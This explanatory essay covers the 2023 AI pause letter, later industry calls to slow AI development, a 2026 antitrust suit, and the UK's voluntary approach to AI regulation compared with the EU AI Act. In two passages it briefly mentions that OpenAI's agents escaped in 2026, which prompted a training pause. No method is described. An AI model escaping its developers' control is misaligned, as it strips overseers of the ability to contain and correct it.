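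### Whether a pause was feasible

The institute pointed out that society had already held back from human cloning, editing genes that children inherit, and some research that makes viruses more dangerous. These are real precedents, but none of them threatened a business in which large companies had invested billions of dollars.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem". Even if all the companies would rather pause together than race, each gains by continuing, whatever its rivals do.

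The signatories' answer was a verifiable pause, which would let each company stop on the condition that the others did, and start again if one cheated. If that failed, a government could deter companies from continuing by punishing those that did, but only if they were within its reach. Hinton, who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, rejected the pause because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here".

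The objection about China is weaker against a short pause than a long one. In a 2026 essay quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. By that reasoning, American companies could have paused for six months in 2023 if their lead was longer than that. Without China's participation, however, they could not have kept extending the pause until the safety rules were ready.

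Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, told the FT in June 2023 that the pause was "not plausibly implementable" and that a public debate about human extinction was an "absurd use of our time". Gomez sold language models, so he had an interest in both opinions. Even Musk had little faith in the plan. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he had signed only to put his view on record.

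### After the letter

No pause followed. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not initially comment on the letter, according to Fortune (2023). In April Altman said at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". This may have met part of the request for a while, but OpenAI set its own schedule, nobody verified it, and it did not bind any rival. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

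Tegmark still considered the letter a success when he spoke to the Guardian in September. He said he had not expected companies to stop, but the letter had made it socially acceptable to worry about AI. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the British government's plans for a summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped, although politicians had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves.

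### Later proposals

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed the pause letter with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition has no end date and would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the pause letter.

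In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not yet call for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Hardly anyone that senior at a leading lab had signed the pause letter three years earlier. The new statement also addressed the old letter's lack of a way to verify a slowdown, which would require such tools. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a company can stop alone, at least after a serious enough accident.

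On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin one without waiting for the government. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

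By then the companies also faced a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the executives' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to collective restraint. It also reports that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

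If the plaintiffs are right, the voluntary pause the signatories wanted in 2023 could have been illegal in the United States, because rivals would have had to agree on it. A moratorium imposed by law would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

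## The UK's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation

On 29 March 2023, the day the FT reported the pause letter, the British government published a white paper on AI that proposed no moratorium and, for the time being, no new law. A white paper does not itself change the law; ministers use it to set out a policy and usually invite comments before they ask Parliament to legislate.

### What the government proposed

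The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) covers systems that are both adaptive and autonomous, including large language models such as GPT-4. An adaptive system learns from data, so it may find patterns that people can't see and do things its programmers did not foresee. This makes its results hard to explain. An autonomous system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to work out who is responsible. Ministers chose these characteristics over a list of technologies because a list would soon be out of date.

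The government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. A chatbot that answers questions for an online clothes shop needs less supervision than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Within their own fields, existing regulators would therefore apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. Ministers decided against a new AI regulator because they thought it would confuse companies and get in the way of existing regulators.

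The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if regulators applied the principles well without it. Even under the duty, a regulator could consider a principle and decide that its sector needed no action.

A team inside government would keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones and check whether regulators interpreted the principles consistently. It would also cover unlikely catastrophes, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Ministers thus acknowledged the pause letter's most serious worry, but planned only to monitor it. They also planned a "sandbox", in which several regulators would advise a company while it developed a product. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had already worked with more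 than 800 businesses in its own sandbox and had got their products to market an estimated 40% faster.

The FT summarised the plan near the end of its pause letter report, which The Irish Times reprinted. It said ministers would ask existing regulators to develop a consistent approach to AI but would not give them new powers or fresh funding at that stage. The summary was fair, and the lack of new powers and funding became one of the critics' main complaints.

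### The argument for guidance before law

The government defended its "pro-innovation" approach by arguing that rules Parliament fixed too early might be wrong, or might cost more than the harm they prevented. It also argued that regulators already understood their own industries, and that clear principles would make people trust AI enough to use it. It therefore concluded that it should begin with guidance and legislate only where experience showed a need.

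Companies had asked for some of this. They told the government that the existing patchwork of rules was confusing, and that small firms could not afford to work out what several regulators wanted.

Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, agreed that flexibility was valuable. The European Union was already having to revise its draft AI law because of large language models, and such revisions are much harder once a law has passed. Guidance is quicker to change. The College of Policing, for example, had told police forces in England and Wales how to use live facial recognition within existing law. But Roberts and colleagues added that guidance protects people only as well as the law behind it. Delaying legislation also gives companies time to build products and habits that are hard to change later.

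A regulator can know its industry well and still know little about AI, so the claim about regulators' expertise is only half right. A government-commissioned report by the Alan Turing Institute found "significant readiness gaps". Roberts and colleagues doubted that regulators could attract enough specialists on public salaries. The UK government admitted that many regulators lacked technical knowledge, and asked whether a shared pool of experts would help. Some regulators told ministers that they might not even have the legal authority to consider the principles. The proposed duty would have helped with that, but ministers had postponed it.

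New powers might also be slow to arrive. Roberts and colleagues pointed to the Digital Markets Unit, which the government set up in 2021 to deal with dominant technology companies. Two years later it still lacked the legal powers to do so. They also criticised a data protection bill that would have required the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to promote growth and innovation and to get government approval for its codes of practice. A regulator in that position might hesitate to issue guidance that ministers considered bad for business.

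Ministers agreed with Roberts and colleagues that public trust would help companies sell AI, but they disagreed about how to earn it. Roberts and colleagues expected weak checks to lead to scandals, which would make the public more suspicious and companies more afraid of lawsuits. Ministers feared that heavy rules would keep useful products off the market. Yet ministers observed that product safety laws had encouraged companies to invent safer products, which suggests that binding rules can promote innovation too. The ministers' own principles gave the public no new rights or means of redress, so they seem unlikely to make people trust AI much more on their own.

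### A hiring tool

The government illustrated its scheme with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers rarely hired in the past. The table explains the five principles and gives an example of how each might apply here.

| Principle | General meaning | Possible step for a hiring tool |
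|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The system works reliably and securely, and somebody keeps checking it for risks | Test the software before use and after each update |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | People can learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, where the risk justifies it, how the system reaches decisions | Tell applicants that software screens their forms, and what it looks for |
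| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unfairly or undermine legal rights | Compare how often it shortlists men and women, or members of different ethnic groups |
| Accountability and governance | It is clear who answers for the system at each stage | Agree on what the software company and the employer must each check |
| Contestability and redress | People can challenge a harmful decision | Let a rejected applicant ask a person to look again |

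The government wanted the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the inspectorate for employment agencies to write joint guidance for such companies. A small software firm could then read one document instead of three and learn what kind of bias test the regulators expected.

The scheme suits this case because strong laws already exist. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not an employer uses software, and data protection law limits decisions that a computer makes alone. A rejected applicant would rely on those laws rather than the principles. Ministers also thought it too soon to settle how the software company and the employer should share legal responsibility, although an applicant's lawyer may raise that question first.

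### A model without a sector

Suppose a bank, a medical software company and a recruitment agency all build products on GPT-4. The FCA can examine the bank's product, the medicines regulator the medical software, and the equality and data protection regulators the hiring tool. A fault in the model may affect all three products, but none of these regulators is responsible for GPT-4 as a whole. The three companies can't explain how OpenAI trained it, because OpenAI has kept that secret.

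The UK government wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within "the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. Even so, it called specific action on such models premature. It worried that developers would innovate less if they had to answer for everything that other companies did with their models.

Ministers suggested one measure aimed at the models themselves, which was to monitor the computing power that companies used for training, perhaps by requiring them to report models above a certain size. But the white paper only asked for opinions on the idea.

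Roberts and colleagues thought the British approach was especially risky for general-purpose AI. Regulators might interpret the same principle differently, and companies might look for the most lenient regulator. Even a well-funded central team would struggle to coordinate so many bodies. This coordination problem is a stronger objection than the shortage of experts, which money could reduce. Knowledge of a sector is little help with a model that isn't tied to one, or with a danger that appears before anyone has sold a product, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped.

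### The EU's AI Act

The EU chose a single law for all sectors. In the column that The Irish Times reprinted, John Thornhill of the FT called it "stiffer" than the British rules but doubted that either would do much to slow the industry. According to the FT's report on the pause letter, companies that broke the EU's rules faced fines of up to €30 million or 6% of global annual turnover, whichever was higher.

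Those were the figures in the draft. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, raised the maximum to €35 million or 7%, but only for practices it bans, such as some forms of social scoring. The maximum for companies that provide general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%.

The EU added its rules for these models late. Lawfare reported that negotiators agreed in December 2023 to create a special category for models that pose a "systemic risk", including those trained with about as much computing power as the most powerful models of the time. The EU thus put into law a version of an idea that British ministers had only asked about.

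Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they trained them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses a systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies, as The Next Web reported that month.

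A company that launched a model like GPT-4 in the EU today would have to record much of what OpenAI withheld in 2023, so that regulators could inspect it. British guidance could not have compelled that. But the EU could not enforce its rules until more than three years after GPT-4's release, so British ministers were right that legislation is slow, though that is also a reason to start early.

### Testing without a law

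The British government soon began to pay more attention to the most advanced models, known as frontier AI. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at which 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That month the government set up the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce mentioned in the white paper. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

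The institute fills part of the gap between the sectors, because its staff test the models themselves. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents or get a company to act when they disagree about safety.

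In February 2024 the government responded to comments on the white paper. It kept the principles voluntary, but allocated £10 million to improve regulators' knowledge of AI and asked several of them to publish their plans. It also accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems would eventually need binding rules. The Labour Party, which won the general election that July, had promised such rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

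### Why there is still no AI law

By early December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law. Companies had to follow laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety, much as they had in 2023. A government spokesperson conceded that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

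Narayan argued against legislating by telling an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who said Narayan was overstating his case. A developer that copies protected work without a licence may have to pay its owners, but that is different from a ban on training. Copyright also offers no protection against a model that a company trains abroad and sells in Britain.

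On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal with AI attacks and loss of control. Within two weeks ministers had proposed a new clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). These powers would go well beyond the white paper, but would not by themselves require every frontier model to pass a test before release.

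On 18 November the MPs on the committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. They recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. His main reason was that companies might respond by denying Britain their most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early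 access to American systems if there were a new regulator.

In the 2023 white paper, ministers argued that it was too early to legislate because nobody knew enough about the technology. Reynolds objects instead that Britain is too small to legislate alone, and learning more about the technology won't remove that objection.

His fear is plausible, since the leading developers are American and could do without British customers. But voluntary access is insecure too. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the companies and the American government to keep it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU can now enforce its own rules, which will provide some evidence on who is right. If companies keep releasing their best models there, the threat to withhold them from Britain will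 look less serious, although the EU is a much larger market to give up.
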